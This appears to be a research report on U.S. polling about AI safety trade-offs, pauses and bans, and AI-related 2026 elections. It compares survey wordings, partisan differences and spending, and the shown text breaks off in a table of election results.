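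An and Zhu (2026), in *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, registered an experiment that comes closer to measuring how much people would give up for a policy. Some participants weigh safety against the collection of personal data by AI that manages traffic, while others read a neutral description with no trade-offs. Everyone rates the importance of the same three policy goals before and after, so the experiment can show whether people's priorities change once they see that one goal comes at the expense of another. However, the trade-off is between privacy and road safety, and no published conjoint experiment appears to measure how much people would give up for rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe.

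## Safety against speed, growth and the race with China

Several pollsters have asked Americans whether they would choose safer AI even if it might have a downside. When the downside was slower progress in AI, between 62% and 86% chose safety. When Public First, a polling firm, described the downside as China taking the lead, 35% chose safety and 43% chose to race. None of the pollsters said how large the downside would be, and none has published separate results for people who fear a catastrophe.

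### What pollsters asked people to give up

In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 76% put safety first and 12% put innovation first. The question mentioned no loss from either choice, unlike questions that attach a loss to at least one option.

Gallup asked about this trade-off in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports the results. Axios' *Americans to business* covers a Harris poll from the same year, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers a Fox News poll. Change Research asked about slower innovation in 2025 and about China in 2026, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) covers both questions. Public First's question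 appears in *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024). In the foreword, the director of the Center for Data Innovation argues that the country must stay at the frontier of AI.

| Pollster and sponsor | Date and sample | Safety option | Speed option | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Published May 2024; U.S. adults | Develop AI responsibly, even if that means slowing down and letting countries like China lead | Develop AI rapidly, to have the world's most powerful systems | 35% | 43% |
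| Change Research | March 23–28, 2025; 2,299 registered voters | Strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if innovation slows | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if risk rises | 62% | 20% |
| Harris, with Axios | 2025; Americans | Build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later | Build AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if that leads to mistakes | 77% | 23% |
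| Gallup, with SCSP | 2025; U.S. adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even if that means reducing those rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News | December 12–15, 2025; 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, to manage potential risks | Rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% | 20% |
| Change Research | April 3–7, 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China potentially takes the lead | Less strict rules | Majority | Not given |
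| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, 2026; U.S. adults | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if AI develops more slowly | Oppose the requirement | 86% | 9% |

Public First's result is the oldest, but differences in wording are more likely than a change in opinion to explain why it differs from the later ones, because other polls from the same few months found plenty of support for caution. In an AI Policy Institute poll from June 2024, reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. In a Republican-aligned poll from May 2024, 66% of voters wanted limits on AI development and 19% wanted it to go as quickly as possible.

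### Slower AI costs most people little

A rule that slows AI down is a sacrifice only for people who want AI to develop quickly, and most Americans don't. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Even among Republicans, 54% said too fast. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast gets both safety and slower development from such a rule, and gives up nothing. The large majorities for safety over speed are therefore good evidence of what people prefer, but little evidence of what they would sacrifice.

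In the Harris question, going slowly means giving up something more appealing, since people who dislike AI might still want the breakthroughs it could bring. Support for going slowly was 77% overall but 63% among millennials. However, the question didn't mention any particular breakthrough, and it presented mistakes as a consequence of going fast.

Gallup's wording favors safety in a less obvious way. The safety option keeps existing rules while the speed option reduces them, so people wary of change have a reason to choose safety. The safety option also combines AI safety with data security, which might appeal to people who mainly worry about hackers stealing their data. SCSP, the sponsor, would presumably have welcomed a public eager to race, so sponsor bias is unlikely to explain the result.

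Quinnipiac and Public First both attached a loss only to the safety option, yet they got the highest and lowest support for safety in the table, so the kind of loss probably matters more than which option it is attached to. Quinnipiac's question is also open to agreement bias, which Public First avoided with a forced choice.

### A lead that might be lost, or will be

Public First's wording makes it sound certain that the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. The responsible option involves "letting" China and others take the lead, while the rapid option would "ensure" that the United States has the most powerful systems. In reality, the country could keep or lose its lead under either policy. Suppose a voter thinks it has a 70% chance of staying ahead if it races and a 50% chance if it takes its time. In her view, slowing down would lower the chance of staying ahead by 20 percentage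 points, but the question's wording implies a drop from 100% to zero.

In 2026, Change Research asked voters about stricter rules and described losing the country's lead only as a possible result. Most voters still chose the rules, and more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. Swartz doesn't give the percentages, so we can't tell whether mentioning China reduced support from the 62% of a year earlier.

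A Politico poll reported in May 2026 asked people whether to prioritize safe, well-regulated AI even if China developed AI faster, or beating China even if that meant fewer safeguards. According to *Poll*, a repost of the story, Trump voters who identify with the MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. In Gallup's poll, where the only tradeoff was slower development, 79% of Republicans had wanted to keep safety rules. The groups and policies aren't identical, but a gap this large suggests that many Republicans who would accept slower AI development wouldn't accept China developing it faster.

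For *AI Toplines* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked the same 1,007 likely voters in June about several policies, so their answers can be compared. It gave them arguments for and against each policy. Respondents were told that opponents of a formal safety review warned of red tape and slower innovation, while opponents of shared international standards warned that China would keep developing AI without restrictions.

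| | Formal safety review: support–oppose | Shared international standards: support–oppose |
|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 65%–19% | 55%–26% |
| Democrats | 64%–24% | 55%–28% |
| Republicans | 66%–18% | 49%–33% |
| Independents | 65%–16% | 60%–16% |

Republicans moved the most, as we would expect if China was the reason. But the opponents of international standards also warned about foreign governments gaining influence over American companies, and some Republicans may have objected to that regardless of China. In a Fox News poll a month earlier, about six in ten Republicans wanted the country to regulate AI independently, while about six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

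### Careful or reckless

A question can also favor safety by making the alternative sound irresponsible. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), sponsored by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked 750 Republican voters which of two White House views they shared. 12% chose "we've got to let the private sector cook", and 71% chose the view that the government would make sure things stayed safe. Both statements came from Trump officials, so party loyalty shouldn't have mattered much. But few people will choose a flippant slogan over a promise of safety, especially when the question mentions no downside to safety.

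The June 2024 question in TIME had a similar problem. It described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who cared only about beating China could have chosen it. The alternative was to go "as fast as possible", which left out anyone who wanted to go fast with some precautions.

Fox News's December question was more even, since each option offered a benefit, either managing risks or staying ahead of countries like China. However, voters who chose the careful approach could assume that the country would stay ahead anyway. Public First ruled out that assumption by pairing the "responsibly" option with a Chinese lead, and only 35% chose it, even though "responsibly" is an attractive word too.

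### Reminding voters about China

Most of these comparisons involve different people answering different questions. But *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), a poll for America's New Majority Project, asked the same 2,000 registered voters the same question twice between May 11 and 14. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates ran it with Gingrich 360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich.

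The share of voters who preferred policies that limited AI development fell from 66% to 50% after they answered questions about China, while the share who preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%. Between the two times they were asked for their preference, voters read that slowing AI in the United States could make China and its Communist Party the world leader. They then said whether rapid development at home or Chinese leadership was the greater risk to Americans' safety, and how far they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI.

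The results by generation are more informative than the total:

| | Quickly as possible: before → after | Limits: before → after | See Chinese leadership as the greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 34% → 35% | 55% → 53% | 23% |
| Millennials | 25% → 33% | 60% → 50% | 41% |
| Gen X | 16% → 36% | 65% → 46% | 44% |
| Baby boomers and older | 14% → 30% | 73% → 52% | 49% |
| All | 19% → 33% | 66% → 50% | 43% |

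Gen Z hardly changed its answers and was also the generation least likely to see Chinese leadership as the greater danger. The two oldest groups had been the most cautious, but they changed their answers the most. This makes it less likely that people changed their answers merely because they noticed what the pollster wanted, since that should have affected every generation. The Gen Z group probably had fewer than 300 people, so its figures are less certain than the rest.

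Fox News's two polls show a similar reversal. In May 2026, when the choice was between protecting the public and promoting innovation, 88% of voters aged 65 and over chose protection, compared with 66% of those under 30. In December 2025, when the reason given for moving quickly was to stay ahead of countries like China, voters under 30 were the more cautious group, which suggests that older Americans worry about AI but worry more about China.

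The 2024 experiment had no control group, and voters heard only one side. A reminder that AI might escape human control could have moved them back. America's New Majority Project, which sponsored the experiment, states that 14% of Americans changed their opinion, but 14 points is the net change, and more people may have switched in both directions. We don't know how long the effect lasted. The sponsor draws the fairly restrained conclusion that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions, but that rapid development remains a minority position.

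Support for limits still led by 17 points after the reminder, but in Public First's poll, published the same month, support for racing led by 8 points. One possible reason is that the repeated question did not include the claim that limits would put China ahead. A voter could worry about China and still choose limits, hoping that China would not get ahead.

### The alternative to beating China

In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked nearly 1,000 people two questions about China, and the answers seem to conflict. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, reports that respondents preferred, by 15 points, keeping Americans safe from AI to keeping the country ahead of China. Trump and Biden voters chose safety at the same rate, 48%. But respondents also preferred, by 43 points, secure AI models that would protect against Chinese competition to less secure models that might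 protect free speech.

These answers are compatible. People put safety above beating China, and they put guarding against China above a form of free speech that depends on less secure AI. The second question didn't make anyone give up safety, since the secure models were also the ones that kept China out. A campaign could claim that the public puts China first or second, depending on which result it cited, so it matters what the pollster asked people to weigh against China.

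### Wanting both safety and the lead

Pollsters who ask only about American leadership in AI usually find that people value it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) surveyed 2,000 people that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at 6 or higher, and 37% gave it a 10. The figures for concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical, at 72% and 38%. RAND called this "a resounding yes" to the question of whether AI is a must-win competition.

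A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less urgency. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% called it extremely or very important for the country to lead in AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. The 77% who called it at least somewhat important is similar to RAND's 72%, but "must-win" is too strong a description of the view of those who chose "somewhat".

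Neither survey asked what people would give up to stay ahead, so neither conflicts with the majorities for safety. In Gallup's poll, most adults favored both safety rules and staying ahead. Eighty percent wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 79% said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, so at least 59% must have held both views (80 + 79 − 100). In Change Research's 2025 survey, 62% wanted strict rules and 65% thought keeping the lead over China was worthwhile, so at least 27% held both views.

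Wanting both is reasonable if there are ways to stay ahead without racing. AIPI (2025) asked 1,228 people in January 2025 how the country should keep its lead over China, and 45% preferred export controls and security requirements that would hold China back, while 25% preferred subsidies and less regulation at home. Another way is to persuade China to slow down too. In the ARI poll, 77% of Republican voters supported Trump negotiating an agreement under which China would accept American rules on AI. Respondents were told he could "force" China to agree, which removes the main difficulty. In the New Majority poll, 74% of voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep such an agreement.

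Americans also disagree about whether the United States is ahead of China in AI. Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. People who think China is already ahead may not see "letting China take the lead" as a loss, or they may see China's lead as a reason to hurry.

Republicans and older people also give more weight to AI leadership. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it extremely or very important, as did 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. Support for safety will therefore fall more among Republicans and older people when a question names China, and a question that names only innovation may not show this difference at all.

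### Whether fear of catastrophe changes the choice

None of these polls breaks down answers to its trade-off question by whether people fear a catastrophe, but some of the published totals limit how large the difference could be. In Quinnipiac's survey, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported safety standards even if development slowed. Even if every concerned person supported the standards, the other 13% must have come from the 27% who weren't concerned or had no opinion, so at least 48% of that group supported them (13 of 27). By the same reasoning, at least 81% of the concerned supported them (59 of 73). Some people therefore accept slower AI without fearing for human survival, though the fear could still make a large difference to support, or none.

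Gallup did break its results down by trust in AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, which is a long way from concern about catastrophe. Among people who wanted to keep safety rules, 30% trusted AI, compared with 56% of those who wanted to develop it as fast as possible. That sounds like a big difference, but turning the percentages around shows that people who trusted AI mostly wanted the rules too:

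| | Keep safety rules | Develop as fast as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI somewhat or fully (31% of adults) | about 77% | about 16% |
| Everyone else (69%) | about 81% | about 6% |

Trust was linked to wanting speed, but only a small minority wanted speed in either group.

Politico asked about this trade-off more directly in September 2026. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63% of adults surveyed saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. If "split" means that about 45% found it acceptable, then at least 18% of respondents (63 − 45) saw the danger but didn't accept slowing down, which would be more than a quarter of those who saw it.

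Belief in the danger differed only moderately by party. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in the same poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About 17% of each group were almost certain of it. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead, so many of them hold that priority while also believing in the danger.

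People who want the United States to race may still fear catastrophe, because they may think a Chinese system would be more dangerous. Several people who chose the frontier in Public First's poll gave reasons like this. One wrote that there was "no telling what an irresponsible nation would do with advanced tech", and another that countries without limits would overtake a country that had them. A Republican man aged 55 to 64 who took the other side thought the country could deal with China better than with "the threat of AI amok". Fear of catastrophe can push people toward either answer, so a comparison of worried and unworried people could show no difference even if worry strongly influenced both choices.

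Public First could make that comparison with data it already has. In the same survey, 22% thought there was more than a 10% chance that a superintelligence would cause human extinction within 100 years, and 40% thought one would try to destroy human civilization. Dupont and colleagues break down the forced choice by age, income, education and politics, but not by these beliefs. Older, wealthier, better educated and more right-wing people were somewhat more likely to choose the frontier, but the differences were slight.

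### A loss without a figure

The poll questions that weigh AI safety against a loss name slower innovation, delayed breakthroughs or a lead for China. None gives the size of the loss, and none mentions lower economic growth or household income. These questions may be an easier test of support for safety than they seem, because they mostly set it against goals that fewer people prioritize. Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll, most adults said growing the economy should be a high priority for the government's approach to AI, but only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

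Slower innovation could also mean very different things. If a safety test delayed each new AI model by a month, few people would notice. But if strict rules reduced economic growth from 2.5% to 2% a year, incomes after ten years would be about 5% lower. A household that would have earned $80,000 would earn about $3,800 less. The 62% who chose strict rules "even if it slows innovation" in Change Research's poll could have been picturing either case.

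## Support for pauses and bans when alternatives and costs are named

About two-thirds of Americans back a pause in AI development when a pollster mentions no alternative or cost. But when the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and mandatory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban. No published poll appears to have tested how support for a pause changes as its cost rises. Surveys on climate policy suggest support could fall quickly.

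### Two-thirds for very different measures

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* measures support for a pause without naming any costs. Verasight, a survey company, asked 1,509 adults between July 30 and August 4, 2025, about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", which would last until stronger regulations were in place. 67% were in favor, including 36% who were strongly in favor, while 16% were opposed and 17% weren't sure. Respondents were told that some experts had proposed the idea, which lends it authority, but critics weren't mentioned. Respondents could also imagine a short pause, since new regulations would end it.

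In 2023, about 60% already backed the open letter's call for a six-month pause, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

Measures that go further get about the same support. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the nonprofit that published the 2023 letter, asked about an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. AIPI asked about making it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research shows it would be safe. AIPI calls this a ban, but it is temporary, so it is a pause.

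In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, Common Dreams reported. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

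| Poll | Measure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Pause until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% | Not given |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, with no regulation as the alternative | 63% | 17% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

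The bill did as well as Verasight's mild pause, even though its permanent ban would be expected to reduce support. Many respondents may have been answering a simpler question, such as whether someone should restrain AI. Almost the same share, 64%, said in AP-NORC's poll that AI was developing too fast. However, these polls used different samples and wording, and concern about AI grew between 2025 and 2026, which could have hidden a loss of support for the tougher measure.

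The pause may also have made the bill's ban more popular than it would have been alone. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, only 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The ban in that headline would also be temporary, since its signatories would lift it once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported building it.

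Although both of the bill's sponsors are on the left, 63% of Republicans supported it, compared with 72% of Democrats. Common Dreams doesn't give the question's wording, so it's unclear whether respondents knew who the sponsors were.

### A ban or guardrails

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute reports three forced choices from its June 2026 poll. The options were no regulation, the temporary ban, and "regulatory guardrails", which would require companies to build protections against extreme risks into their most advanced systems. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each option.

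| | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails – no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Temporary ban – no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| Guardrails – temporary ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |

These results are consistent with majority support for a pause. A voter who ranks guardrails first, a pause second and no regulation last would tell Verasight that she supports a pause, because the only alternative she has in mind is the current lack of rules. With the same preferences, she would choose AIPI's ban over no regulation, and guardrails over the ban.

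Many voters seem to be like her. The ban was chosen by 63% over no regulation, but by only 21% over guardrails. So at least two-thirds of the 63% (42 of 63) didn't choose the ban once guardrails were available. The AI Policy Institute concludes that the 63% were mostly rejecting a lack of regulation, which seems right.

The wording made guardrails hard to reject, though, because it implied, as in AIPI's battleground polls, that they would keep AI under control. AIPI notes elsewhere in *The AI Safety Majority* that supporters of regulation consider keeping AI under human control an unsolved problem. More voters might have chosen the ban if they had heard that nobody yet knows how to build reliable guardrails.

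The word "ban" may also have reduced support. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Since 66% preferred guardrails to the ban, at least 48% of voters must have held both views (82 + 66 − 100). The ban was stricter, because it would have covered anything more powerful than today's AI, and agreement bias probably raised the 82%. Even so, some voters may accept most of what a pause involves but dislike the idea of making AI illegal.

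Other polls that offer a middle course also find support for it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% favored slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. Those people could take either side if the two policies were debated as alternatives.

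Support for banning local data centers fell by 19 points when the alternative included AI guardrails, compared with 42 points for banning more powerful AI. AIPI found that 57% would ban new data centers in their community and 21% would allow them with no AI rules. When the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose guardrails. AI guardrails don't address a data center's water use or its effect on electricity bills, so people who object to the data center itself have little reason to switch. But someone who wants to ban powerful AI because it might escape human control can reasonably accept guardrails meant to prevent that.

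### Giving critics a say

The AI Policy Institute says that it paired most policy options with their strongest objection. It didn't do so in the choices between guardrails, a ban and no regulation, which mention no drawback to any of them. But in 11 other questions, AIPI gave voters an argument against stricter oversight, usually alongside an argument for it:

| Policy | Argument against it | For | Against |
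|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI companies | Costly compliance, slower development | 70% | 14% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Costly legal disputes, leaks of company information | 69% | 14% |
| Focus on safety review, not on AI opportunity | Companies should innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign rivals | 69% | 19% |
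| Formal review like that for new drugs, not light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Formal safety review | Red tape, slower innovation, too much official control | 65% | 19% |
| Export controls on AI | Less competitive American companies, new rivals abroad | 64% | 16% |
| A permanent legal basis for the federal AI testing office | Bureaucracy, too much government influence | 64% | 17% |
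| Government-led safety standards, not company-led ones | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% |
| Government tests for national security risks | Too much government influence, slower development | 59% | 23% |
| Shared international standards | Constraints on American AI while China continues without restrictions | 55% | 26% |

All of these policies kept majority support, but none of them is a pause. Voters could also dismiss arguments such as the claim that tests "would slow innovation" as things critics would say anyway, which would be harder if the pollster had stated them as fact.

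The table can't show how much the arguments reduced support, because AIPI didn't ask a comparison group the same questions without them. In a question with no counterargument, voters preferred required safety review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. This is close to the result for formal safety review, but the voters had just read the arguments about red tape and slow innovation. Small changes in a policy's description may also affect support as much as its drawbacks do. The objections to mandatory safety tests and to government tests for national security risks were similar, but support differed by 12 points.

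A University of Maryland survey (2025) is better evidence that people will accept some cost. Majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but still favored all five proposed AI regulations in the survey. They supported rules they thought might well have a downside, though they didn't know how large it would be.

### One country or all of them

A pause by the United States alone would risk letting China catch up, but a worldwide pause wouldn't if everyone complied. Pollsters rarely say which kind they mean, so respondents have to guess. Even the ban score in the study by Bullock and colleagues combines two statements about global bans with one that doesn't say where the ban would apply.

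An online survey of 1,484 Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people small sums to answer questionnaires, suggests that this could matter. More respondents opposed a pause on further AI research than supported it. The question covered all AI research and gave no condition for ending the pause, which may be why it drew so much less support than Verasight's. Some respondents wrote in optional comments that they would support a worldwide pause but not an American one, because China would catch up.

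These comments are weak evidence. People who write comments may differ from those who don't, and they may be justifying an answer they gave for another reason. Nobody published a count of how many made this point, so the percentage is unknown. The panel consists of people who signed up to take online surveys. The sample matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity, but it may not have matched on attitudes to technology.

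A better test would ask a random half of respondents about an American pause and the other half about a pause that China had also agreed to. No published survey appears to have done this. The closest is Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, in which Americans chose national and international rules about equally often. But a national rule in that experiment didn't necessarily mean falling behind other countries.

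Making a pause international could lose some supporters and gain others. Most Republicans in Fox News's May 2026 poll wanted the US to regulate AI on its own, and independents were evenly split. Someone who opposes an American pause because of China may not trust China to keep an agreement either. That person's support probably depends mostly on whether inspectors could catch cheating, a condition that pause questions don't include.

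### Climate fees and the price of a pause

None of these questions about pauses and bans mentions a sum of money, a delay to new medicines, lost jobs or a fall in the stock market. No AI poll appears to vary the size of any such cost, so we have to look to other subjects for an idea of how support might change.

In November 2018, the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute asked Americans whether they would pay a monthly fee on their electricity bills to combat climate change. While 57% said they would pay $1 a month, only 23% said they would pay $40.

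Nearly everyone can afford $1 a month, so most of the 43% who wouldn't pay a $1 monthly climate fee presumably objected to something else, such as the idea of the fee or how the government would spend the money. If attitudes to AI are similar, a pause could lose many supporters as soon as a pollster mentions a fee, and more as the fee rises.

The comparison could fail for several reasons. The parties have disagreed about climate change for decades, but majorities of both support an AI pause, so fewer people might reject an AI fee on principle. People also easily notice a fee on their electricity bill, while the cost of a pause would mostly be lost growth, which households might never connect with the policy. And many Americans would welcome a slowdown for its own sake, particularly if they thought it would protect their job.

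However, the sums could be much larger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the fact that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP annually, or a little under $5,000 per person. By comparison, more than three-quarters of Americans wouldn't pay a climate fee of $40 a month, or $480 a year.

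This calculation estimates what safety is worth, which may be more than people are willing to pay. They do sometimes accept very large costs. By the same analysis, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But people were already dying then, and much of the public had little say in the restrictions.

### What one percentage leaves out

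A support curve shows the share of people who would still support a policy at each price. Suppose researchers asked voters about a pause and gave each of them one of six annual costs per household, chosen at random. In this invented example, 27% of voters think extinction from AI is likely, as in The Argument's poll:

| Cost per household per year | Think extinction likely | Everyone else | All voters |
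|---|---|---|---|
| None named | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| $50 | 62% | 41% | 47% |
| $100 | 58% | 30% | 38% |
| $250 | 52% | 15% | 25% |
| $500 | 44% | 6% | 16% |
| $1,000 | 31% | 2% | 10% |

Most people who fear extinction would still support a pause at $250 a year, while everyone else's support would drop below half at about $33. An ordinary poll would report only the top row, where two-thirds support a pause whether or not they fear extinction, so the fear would seem to have no effect on behavior.

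The curve also gives a minimum for the average amount that people would pay. Among those who think extinction likely, 62% would pay at least $50, 58% would pay at least another $50 to reach $100, 52% another $150 to reach $250, and so on:

0.62 × $50 + 0.58 × $50 + 0.52 × $150 + 0.44 × $250 + 0.31 × $500 = $403.

The same calculation gives $83 for everyone else. People who fear extinction would therefore pay roughly five times as much, even though both groups gave the same answer when no price was mentioned.

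Real results could just as easily show the opposite. If 85% of people who fear extinction and 60% of everyone else supported a free pause, but only 20% of each group would pay $50 for one, fear would seem important in a poll that left out the cost but would have almost no effect on willingness to pay.

Researchers could test this at a modest cost. With 3,000 respondents, 500 would see each price, and about 135 of those would think extinction likely. That is enough to detect a gap like the 28 points at $100 in the example, but not a gap of five points. The main weakness would be hypothetical bias. If people who think extinction likely overstated what they would pay by more than others did, the gap would look larger than it is.

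## What happened when AI was at stake in real elections

In 2026, Americans voted in a congressional primary centered on AI safety, in general elections with heavy AI-related spending and advertising about data centers, and in 41 local contests over data center development. Unlike survey respondents, these voters had to live with the result. Voters most clearly rejected AI development in the local contests, though mostly for reasons such as electricity bills and water. No 2026 contest showed whether people who fear an AI catastrophe voted differently from everyone else.

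### The Bores primary

Alex Bores came closer than any other prominent candidate to running on AI safety itself. As a member of the New York State Assembly, he sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI systems. He then made AI regulation the main issue of his campaign for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* called the race one of the purest tests of voter sentiment on AI in this election cycle. On June 23, Bores finished second among eight candidates. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won with 39% of the vote.

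AI companies and their investors spent heavily on both sides through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

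*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the spending for Bores at $19 million because it includes other groups that favor AI safety rules. Most of the difference may come from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who had pledged $3.5 million (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026). On either figure, AI-linked groups spent about twice as much helping Bores as attacking him, so his defeat doesn't show that spending by opponents of regulation decided the race.

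The winner, Lasher, also supported AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected it either. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A voter who feared an AI catastrophe could have chosen either man, since they differed mainly in how much they talked about AI.

Even voters who wanted strict rules had a reason to oppose Bores, because his rivals argued that Anthropic's ties to Public First made him the industry's candidate. Jack Schlossberg, who finished third, said Bores was "in the pocket of big tech". Lasher said he would handle regulation better than Bores because no big AI company was backing him.

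Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and New York's governor both endorsed him. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, report that former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Lasher, his former aide.

The attacks may have helped Bores more than they hurt him. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in that account because his group favors AI safety rules. But Weigel (2025) also wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, seven months before the vote, that Bores was nowhere near the lead when the attacks began. His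 rise could reflect support for his AI policy, sympathy for a candidate under attack by billionaires, or the fame and advertising that followed.

No known poll of the district asked about AI. Emerson College Polling found Lasher ahead by 22% to 20% in mid-May, with 32% undecided, but reported nothing about AI. AARP (2026), the organization for older Americans, asked 416 Democrats aged 50 and over which of 11 issues mattered most to their vote. Threats to democracy was chosen by 49% and prices by 9%, but AI wasn't on the list. AARP expected this age group to cast 65% to 75% of the votes.

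A win for Bores would have been almost as hard to interpret. Brad Carson, who chairs Public First, told NOTUS before the vote that even a very narrow loss would prove that AI regulation had political support. He also gave the sounder advice not to read too much into the result.

Even Bores didn't campaign mainly on catastrophe. He wanted to tax companies' use of AI, protect children, and make large AI companies disclose how they test their systems for safety. Only the last has much to do with catastrophic risk. When he explained to NOTUS why voters would care about AI, he gave the example of a child whose obsession with a chatbot affects their mental health.

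Candidates who challenged the AI industry had mixed results in two Republican contests in Utah decided the same day. Doug Fiefia, a state legislator, won his race for the state Senate after refusing to drop an AI transparency bill that the White House opposed. But Karianne Lisonbee lost to Congressman Blake Moore after trying to make his position on a huge proposed data center a central issue. Moore hadn't opposed the project and had stressed the importance of data centers to national security. Both results fit Axios' conclusion that challenging the AI industry isn't politically toxic, which is a weaker claim than saying it wins votes.

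### Nine losses, all Republican

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races that had been called by the morning after the November election. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI industry super PACs lost nine of them. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on losing sides in the 12 races and $28.3 million on winning ones.

The table uses White's figures for each race. "AI safety" marks money from groups that favor stronger regulation.

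| Race | Side the money favored | Money, in millions | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | Republican | Crypto $64 | Democrat |
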